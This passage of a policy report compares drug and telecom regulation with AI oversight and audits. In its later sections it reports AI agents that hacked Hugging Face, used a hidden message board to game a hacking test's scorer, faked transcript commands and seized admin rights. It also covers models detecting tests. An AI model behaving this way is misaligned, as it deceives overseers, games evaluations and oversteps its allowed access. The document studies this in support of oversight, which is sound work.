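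## What does drug regulation show?

A new drug can't be sold in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas a bank can do business until an examiner objects. The company must prove that the drug is safe and works, so the FDA rarely struggles to get information before the drug goes on sale.

Congress imposed these duties after two disasters described in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, including children. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. Thalidomide, a drug used for morning sickness, later caused severe birth defects in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required evidence of efficacy too.

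The 1962 law also required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed thalidomide, kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.

### From the first trial to the pharmacy

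| Stage | What the company must provide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before trials on people | Laboratory and animal results, and a trial plan | The FDA has 30 days to object |
| During trials | Reports of potential serious risks | 15 days, or 7 for an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening |
| Application to sell | Full trial reports and data on individual patients | The FDA aims to decide within 10 months of accepting the application, or 6 for priority drugs |
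| Manufacturing | Entry to the factory and access to records | Any reasonable time |
| After approval | Reports of serious and unexpected side effects | 15 days |

Drug trials on people normally have three phases. The first tests safety and dosage on fewer than 100 people over several months, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The second involves up to several hundred patients and can last two years. The third involves up to 3,000 and can last four. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the *endpoints*, the measurements that will show whether the drug works, such as survival or the size of a tumour. This makes it harder for the company to afterwards pick whichever result looks best.

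FDA staff then analyse the patient data themselves. The AI Now Institute points out that their conclusions sometimes contradict the company's. Since 2007, the agency has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs.

After a drug is approved, the company has 15 days to report to the FDA any side effect that is both "serious and unexpected", according to the federal regulations published by eCFR. Serious effects include death, a stay in hospital and lasting disability, and an effect is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it. The company must report such an effect even if it doubts the drug caused it. During trials, the regulations require the company to warn the FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug.

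American states ask AI labs to make a harder judgement than drug reporting requires, such as whether a model's deception has increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under a rule modelled on drug reporting, labs would only have to decide whether an agent had entered a system without permission. The FDA also publishes side-effect reports in a database, without patients' names, whereas the states will publish only totals.

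### Why companies let inspectors in

FDA inspectors can enter a drug factory at reasonable times once they show their credentials and a written notice. They do not need to suspect a violation. They can examine records, files and processes that bear on whether the company is breaking the law, but U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars them from inspecting financial data, prices, most personnel files and some research. They can still examine research on new drugs that the company must report to the FDA.

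Refusing entry is an offence in itself under U.S. law, as is refusing access to required records or failing to make a required report. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2012 Congress added a penalty that probably matters more to a large company. If a factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the drugs made there count as adulterated and are illegal to sell. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains how the rule is applied, and AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls it a powerful bargaining tool.

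If the only penalty for refusing an inspection were a fine, a drug company might rather pay it than hand over factory records revealing contamination serious enough to stop sales. Under the FDA's rules, refusal also stops sales, so the company gains nothing by hiding the records. An AI lab that defies the FTC can go on selling while the agency asks a court for help. A law like the FDA's would suspend sales of an AI model while its developer obstructed an inspection.

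Companies can still fool inspectors. The Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy gave the FDA invented test data for years, and the agency learned much of what it knew about the fraud from a former Ranbaxy employee, Dinesh Thakur. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

### The drugs that never arrived

Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year in the decade after it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of the fall was due to the law. He used the pre-1962 relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict the number in later years. The prediction stayed near 40 a year, so he attributed the gap to regulation. He also found little evidence that useless drugs had cost patients much before 1962. He calculated that, on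 balance, the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

Critics found other causes for the decline. The number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not then require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests that the American law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug and so caused only part of the decline.

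Later evidence gives less support to Peltzman's view of useless drugs. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review more than 3,000 products that it had cleared on safety alone, and it eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, so experience in the market had not revealed that they didn't work.

Approval therefore slowed innovation, though probably by less than Peltzman thought, and it also removed many drugs that did not work. Officials have an incentive to be too slow, because the public blames them for a dangerous drug they approve but rarely notices a good one they delay. An AI regulator would have the same incentive. If it held back a model that was good at finding security flaws, for instance, hospitals and banks would probably never know that they could have used it to repair their systems.

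### Vioxx and the limits of approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Trials are also short, and the people in them tend to be healthier than ordinary patients, as the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills notes. The FDA therefore depends on what it learns after a drug goes on sale, when its powers are weaker.

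The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year Merck gave the agency results from a trial of about 8,000 patients, in which 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The medical journal that published the trial reported only 17 of the 20, so the FDA had better data than doctors did. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning or a further trial, and it negotiated with Merck over the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

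The failure resembles the one at Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors were also slow to act on warnings. But the FDA had less power to act than they did. In 2007 Congress gave the agency authority to order safety studies and label changes after approving a drug.

Withdrawing an AI model can be much easier or much harder than withdrawing a drug. If a lab runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off every customer within minutes. Once a lab has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so the case for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models.

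### Who pays the reviewers

The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. Fees from the companies it regulates supplied nearly half of that, and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992 so the agency could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. It renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years.

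Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the deadlines also seem to have affected decisions. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data, but the researchers still found the pattern after making corrections.

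The AI Now Institute warns that fees give companies leverage over their regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless recommends mandatory fees for AI, to fund a regulator as well as those for medicines or aviation. The leverage could be greater in AI because there are few frontier labs. If five companies supplied half an agency's budget, each would pay for a tenth of it on average. A levy that Congress set by formula would be safer than one the labs negotiated.

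### Proposals to copy approval for AI

The two institutes disagree about what regulators should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants them to approve foundation models before they go on the market, with further approval for high-risk uses, because a fault in a model can spread to every product built on it. The AI Now Institute takes no position on creating a new agency, but thinks FDA-style review suits finished products better. An agency can test whether software reads X-rays accurately, but it cannot list everything people might do with a general model. For general models, AI Now would at least require clear documentation, including of the training data.

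Two labs made their own proposals in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI now tests models only with the developer's consent. Under the proposal, it would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The lab would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the lab could release the model without penalty.

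*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary on this plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that a test is not really a gate if the tester cannot withhold permission. Publishing a bad result might be enough to discipline a lab over ordinary risks, but neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Khan also objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs out of time. OpenAI's version would leave CAISI weaker than the FDA was under the 1938 law, which at least let Kelsey refuse an application, a power she needed to stop thalidomide.

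OpenAI's plan does avoid making one office a censor over every release, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. Anthropic (2026) tries to limit official discretion differently. Its framework would require each large developer to hire an independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's best models and unredacted risk reports. The framework also offers governments several options for blocking or deterring dangerous releases. For example, an agency might ban further releases if the lab skipped a required report, the evaluator lacked time or access, or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, a government could require the agency to win a court case first, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

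With both safeguards in place, this system would be very different from drug approval. The FDA's own scientists decide whether the evidence is good enough, and an applicant who disagrees has to wait. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's limits, a lab with complete paperwork and a favourable evaluation could release a model even if government scientists thought it dangerous. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

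In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but models his proposed AI regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. He also complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and asks for faster approval of medicines developed with AI. The two positions are consistent if AI is the more dangerous product, but they show why labs would resist anything as slow as drug review. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The accusation has some basis in experience with drugs, since large companies can more easily bear heavy testing costs.

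Members of Congress have also proposed compulsory testing in two bills, neither of which has become law. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit the most powerful systems to the Department of Energy before release, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, includes a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

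### A product without a single use

A company that applies to sell a blood-pressure drug specifies who should take it, at what dose and for what purpose, and a trial can measure the drug's effect on blood pressure. A general-purpose AI model may write a contract for one user and search for software flaws for the next, so no trial can show that it "works" in the FDA's sense.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of this problem by testing only for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Such a test can have something like an endpoint, for example how much further novices get with the model than without it, though these measurements are still unreliable. But neither plan requires evidence of benefits. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because the trials also show how much longer patients live. An agency that measured only a model's dangers would have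 no benefits to weigh them against, and would have to set an acceptable level of risk in advance. AI Now Institute would make developers demonstrate benefits as well, which seems workable for a medical chatbot but much less workable for the model it runs on.

Models also change faster than drugs. Labs release new ones every few months, so a trial lasting years would amount to a ban. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software by letting a developer agree a plan for future changes when it first applies. The developer then needs new approval only for changes outside the plan, such as a new use. Such a plan is harder to write for a frontier model, because new abilities can appear without anyone intending them.

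The most serious mismatch between drugs and AI models is in timing. A drug in a company's laboratory cannot harm the public unless somebody takes it, so a check before sale catches most of the danger. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased, so an evaluation before public release would have come too late. OpenAI's proposal, published five weeks before the attack began, would also limit compulsory incident reports to "deployed models", which might have excluded that model. It does call for outside assessors to periodically review labs' internal use of models and their monitoring, but not for anyone to approve a dangerous test.

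The better precedent is the FDA's control over drug trials, which exists because the trials themselves can hurt people. A regulator could similarly require a lab to show, before letting an agent practise cyberattacks, how it had isolated the network, who would monitor the agent and how they would stop it. Labs run too many tests for a regulator to approve each one, but it could approve the test environment and require a new application when the lab changed it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an even earlier step, advance notice of large training runs.

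Enforcement would be harder than it is for drugs. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics board, so many people outside the company know about it. An AI lab can run a cyberattack test on its own computers without anyone outside knowing.

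## What does telecommunications regulation show?

American telephone companies must serve the public on fair terms, open their records to officials and report serious failures within hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces these duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Its rules on reporting failures are a useful model for AI incident reports because they set numerical thresholds for what a company must report and deadlines for reporting it.

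### Common carriers and their books

A *common carrier* carries people, goods or messages for anyone who pays. English courts made ferrymen and innkeepers serve all comers centuries before the telephone, and the 1934 Act put telephone and telegraph companies under a similar duty. A carrier must supply service on reasonable request, charge "just and reasonable" prices and treat customers alike unless it has a good reason not to.

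The FCC also decides who may operate. It can grant a radio licence, or approve its transfer, only if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience and necessity". Congress never defined that phrase. The Supreme Court held in *NBC v. United States* (1943) that the phrase was specific enough to be law, but it still leaves commissioners plenty of room to bargain. In May 2025 the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of another carrier, Frontier, a day after Verizon told the agency that it would end its diversity programmes. A law that licensed AI labs under an equally open standard would invite similar bargains.

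| Subject | What the 1934 Act lets the FCC do |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Prescribe how carriers keep them, and inspect accounts, records and correspondence at any time |
| Management | Inquire into how a carrier runs its business, and demand full information from the carrier and its owners |
| Lines | Require a certificate before a carrier builds or abandons one |
| Radio licences | Grant, refuse or revoke them |

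The FCC can use its powers over accounts and management without suspecting a violation, so they are legally supervisory powers. It needed the accounts mainly to set prices when AT&T had a near-monopoly, and it has relaxed many controls since competitors arrived. In March 2026 it gave carriers blanket permission to stop selling some older services over copper wire to new customers. But it can still act severely, as it did in 2021 when it withdrew China Telecom's authority to operate in the United States on national-security grounds. A federal appeals court upheld that decision.

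Officials would learn little about a lab's safety from its accounts. The power over management would be more useful, since they could ask how executives handle warnings from staff.

### Why broadband escaped

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a *telecommunications service*, which carries a customer's information unchanged, from an *information service*, which offers a way to generate, store or process information. Common-carrier duties apply only to telecommunications services. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024. The 2015 and 2024 decisions supported "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for priority.

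Courts had let the FCC reverse its position because they deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the latest rules, holding that broadband providers offer an information service.

A chatbot generates information, so it fits that category even more clearly than broadband does. The FCC therefore could not make AI labs common carriers without a new statute. The duty would also conflict with some safety measures. A telephone company does not screen the content of calls before connecting them, whereas a lab is supposed to refuse a customer who wants help with a biological weapon. Congress would have to write exceptions to allow such refusals, and labs and customers would argue about their scope.

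### How to count an outage

The FCC first required outage reports in 1992, after software faults in 1991 cut off telephone service to millions of people. The rule covered landline and cable companies, and in 2004 the FCC extended it to mobile and satellite networks. The industry had proposed a voluntary scheme. The Department of Homeland Security was willing to accept one if every carrier gave "an absolute commitment" to take part, but the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) found no evidence that every carrier would.

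Under the general threshold, an outage must last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect at least 900,000 *user-minutes* (the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes).

| Users potentially affected | Length | User-minutes | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 60 minutes | 600,000 | No |
| 10,000 | 90 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
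| 1,000,000 | 20 minutes | 20,000,000 | No, because it is too short |

The word "potentially" matters because the number of people an outage affects depends on when it happens. Carriers wanted to count blocked calls, but a switch that fails at three in the morning blocks very few. The FCC wanted such failures reported anyway, because the same fault at noon could affect thousands of people. A landline company must also report any outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affects a major military base, a nuclear plant or a main airport on the official priority list, regardless of the number of users.

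The company has 120 minutes from discovering the outage to send a brief notice of what has failed and where. A fuller report is due within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. The final report must give the root cause and state whether missing backup equipment contributed, and the person who files it must swear that it is accurate. Internet telephone companies usually have 24 hours to send the first notice and don't have to file the 72-hour report.

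OpenAI had found its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare statistics site by 12 August 2026. Under the FCC's main deadlines, it would have had to file a notice that day, a fuller report by 15 August and a sworn final report by 11 September. It first emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

That email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. By contrast, the FCC says a telephone company must contact an affected emergency call centre by phone and in writing within 30 minutes of discovering an outage, and must confirm the centre's contact details every year. A lab cannot keep up-to-date contact details for every organisation its agents might reach. A government could instead run one desk that takes reports around the clock and passes them on, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for oil spills and railway accidents.

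### What the reports taught

Companies filed only about 200 reports a year before the 2004 extension, few enough to study closely. In 1997 Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, published an analysis of two years of these reports. Human error caused about half of the outages, including mistakes by telephone staff and by outsiders, such as construction crews who cut cables. Overloads caused only 6% of the outages but 44% of the service time that customers lost. Software errors caused 14% of the outages but only 2% of the lost service time. Counting outages alone would therefore have overstated the harm from software errors and understated the need for spare capacity.

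FCC staff used the reports to advise the industry committees that write recommended practices. It is hard to know how many outages this prevented, because every large carrier had to report, which left no comparison group. Large failures still happen. In February 2024, AT&T's mobile network went down for at least 12 hours, blocking more than 92 million calls and over 25,000 attempts to reach the 911 emergency line. The FCC investigated and published its finding that AT&T had installed misconfigured equipment without following its own review procedures. The investigators referred the matter to the FCC's enforcement bureau.

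*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that collecting reports does not reduce risk unless somebody works out the causes and acts on them. It describes such analysis as still young in AI. The labs have the beginnings of an industry committee in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

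### Testing networks before they fail

Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires network companies to identify and reduce security risks before anything goes wrong. To check whether they are doing so, Ofcom can order a company to run particular tests or to admit outside testers, who may use the techniques a real attacker would. Ofcom's staff can enter business premises, watch operations, inspect equipment and interview employees. The company pays Ofcom's reasonable costs. Breaking the security duties can bring a fine of up to 10% of turnover.

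Companies must also tell Ofcom about an attack that has done no damage yet if it has put the intruder in a position to cause a serious failure later. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent that obtained another company's passwords but did not use them.

These powers took effect in October 2022, and there is little public evidence of how well they work. In June 2023 a fault at BT caused nearly 14,000 emergency calls to fail. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, finding that the company had lacked adequate warning systems and procedures for judging how serious the problem was. The largest companies had until March 2024 to introduce the first security measures, so the failure is not a fair test of the new regime.

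The British approach suits AI labs because testers can test a company's defences without measuring how dangerous everything behind them is. A tester who tried to reach an outside website from inside one of Irregular's exercises could have found the open internet connection before any model did.

### Choices for AI incident reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both, because a company that expects a fine has reason to disclose less.

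| System | Who receives reports | Compulsory? | Near misses | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone outages | FCC, which also enforces | Yes | Partly, by counting potential users | Usually nothing about a particular outage |
| Drug side effects | FDA, which also enforces | Yes, for companies | No | A database without patients' names |
| Aviation safety reports | NASA, which cannot punish | No | Yes | Reports without names |
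| State AI laws | State offices; attorneys general enforce | Yes | Mostly no | Anonymised totals |

**Near misses.** In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that covered only serious harm would miss most of that evidence. GovAI, an AI-governance think tank, recommends requiring labs to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold.

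*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting is a relatively small burden, because companies report only when something happens, and officials can ask for more detail about worse events. That argument is weaker when labs are examining tens of thousands of odd episodes. Regulators can also ask for too much. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) removed low-value questions and the final report requirement from its separate disaster reporting system. A lab could send a one-line entry for each minor episode and a full account only for episodes in which an agent crossed a boundary.

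A vague or badly drawn threshold gives companies a way to avoid regulation. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches, according to research cited by Wei and Heim.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA does not regulate the airlines. American railways copied the system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that a voluntary scheme for AI would do better, because labs compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also point out that trade unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, and AI companies have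 almost no unions. If one of five frontier labs stayed out, officials would get no reports from a fifth of the industry.

GovAI's proposal to require near-miss reports departs from common practice, since near-miss systems are usually voluntary. The FCC's experience supports the proposal because officials need complete information and cannot count on every competitor to volunteer it. A workable compromise would be to make labs report near misses to a body that cannot punish them, such as NIST, and report actual break-ins to an enforcer as well. NIST already accepts voluntary reports of both.

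GovAI proposes piloting *safe harbours*, which shield a company from some penalties if it reports early and frankly. The White House task force has proposed a federal version. The protection should cover the event but never its concealment, or a lab could wait until a journalist called and then claim protection. Employees need a different kind of protection, because Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisal is a main reason people do not report, and that it persists even when a system is anonymous.

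Outage reports to the FCC were public until 2004. After the attacks of September 2001, officials worried that the reports would show terrorists where networks were weak, and the FCC now presumes that the reports are confidential. State agencies can see reports about their own areas but may publish only totals that combine data from at least four companies. There are perhaps three to six frontier labs in the world, so the same rule could leave an AI regulator with almost nothing to publish.

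The security argument for keeping reports secret is also weaker for AI once a lab has fixed the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their break-ins within weeks of discovering them, without obvious harm to their security. That experience supports keeping first reports confidential and publishing final ones, rather than keeping both secret permanently.

### Failures that nobody notices

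Customers notice when a telephone network fails. They complain and reporters hear about it, so a company that didn't report the outage would soon have to explain itself to the FCC. Most organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 didn't notice. The FCC's deadlines also start when the company discovers the outage. That usually takes minutes, whereas the labs took weeks or months to discover the break-ins.

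The size of an AI incident is also harder to measure. A telephone company knows how many numbers each switch serves. A lab could count how many outside systems an agent entered and for how long, but those figures might be a poor measure of the danger. In May OpenAI's agents targeted one registry, RubyGems, whose code goes into a great deal of other software. Counting potential victims, as the FCC does, would make this a large event, but someone would have to guess what the agents could have done next. The FCC's list of special places is easier to copy. A law could make any unauthorised entry to a government system, hospital or software registry reportable, without anyone having to estimate the harm.

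Sometimes no company is in a position to report. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its tactics as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in.

For models that labs run themselves, the records are the best substitute for customers' complaints. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its developer. It also wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents and near misses. Investigators could then search for events that a lab had missed or left out, if they had the skill to interpret what they found.

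## Can anyone outside a lab judge whether its models are safe?

An official who demanded OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in would receive more than a thousand transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents wrote in their own jargon and faked some of the entries. Without expert help, the official would have to rely on OpenAI's summary. Regulators with the power to demand information therefore also need people who can interpret it, and what those people can conclude depends on what the lab lets them see.

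### What each kind of access can test

| What the assessor gets | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public access: the released model and published documents | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests; whether others can repeat the lab's published results | Unreleased models, internal use, past incidents |
| Deeper model access: versions without filters, the model's written reasoning, or its weights | What the model could do if someone removed its safeguards | How the lab uses and guards the model |
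| Internal documents and logs | Whether the lab followed its safety framework; what happened in an incident | Anything the lab did not record or hand over |
| Staff interviews | Who saw a warning and why they dismissed it; which other records exist | Anything staff do not know or will not say |

Anyone can ask Anthropic's public chatbot dangerous questions, for example, but only internal records would show that filters were missing on its contractors' platforms.

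Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that asking a model questions is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester who has the weights can search mathematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or retrain the model to see which abilities its safety training had hidden.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they would check continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company were trying to deceive them. The paper proposes AAL-1 as a starting point for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for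 the leading labs. The top two levels depend partly on methods that nobody has developed yet.

Labels like these would be useful even if no law required them, because "an outside evaluator found no serious problem" can now mean either that someone spent a week with the chatbot or that they spent several months with the logs.

METR's access has grown quickly. It received internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The labs gave access voluntarily in each case.

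### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They had planned to stay for two days and work mainly from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice. It eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board itself. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

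The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system meant only for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

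The transcripts suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the test's answers, which is the usual explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

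An investigator with only network logs would have seen the break-in but not this reason for it. The evidence was in the agents' *chains of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it acts, which OpenAI does not normally show outsiders in full. The notes also show that agents realised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked commands. All the faking the investigators found was small and obvious, and the agents wrote in their notes that it was meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

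### What the investigators could not rule out

The investigators could have missed more elaborate faking. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. By the time OpenAI collected the board's contents on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them alter the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but could not rule it out.

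Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One assistant reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

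The agreed scope left out other questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread and whether similar incidents were common. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not test the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

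OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. It also cut some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it, but readers cannot check this.

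Wijk and colleagues also admit that they did not want to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to return would not have had the same worry.

### Anthropic's risk report, before and after deeper access

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the models were hiding strong abilities and very unlikely that they had severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. If the models did cause trouble, it expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm.

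METR reviewed this argument only lightly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited abilities also becomes outdated with each more capable model.

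The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

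In May, METR (2026) had similarly found the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report on automated research inadequate, but agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since.

METR had much more access for its next review, including to extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it considered it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

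Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

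Deeper access therefore made METR's work better informed but harder for anyone else to verify. A government office with the right to read the full version could check it without revealing anything to competitors. Illinois's audit law does not give a government office that right.

### Models that suspect a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models can also detect signs of a test, such as an unrealistically easy chance to misbehave. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it can arise without anyone programming it.

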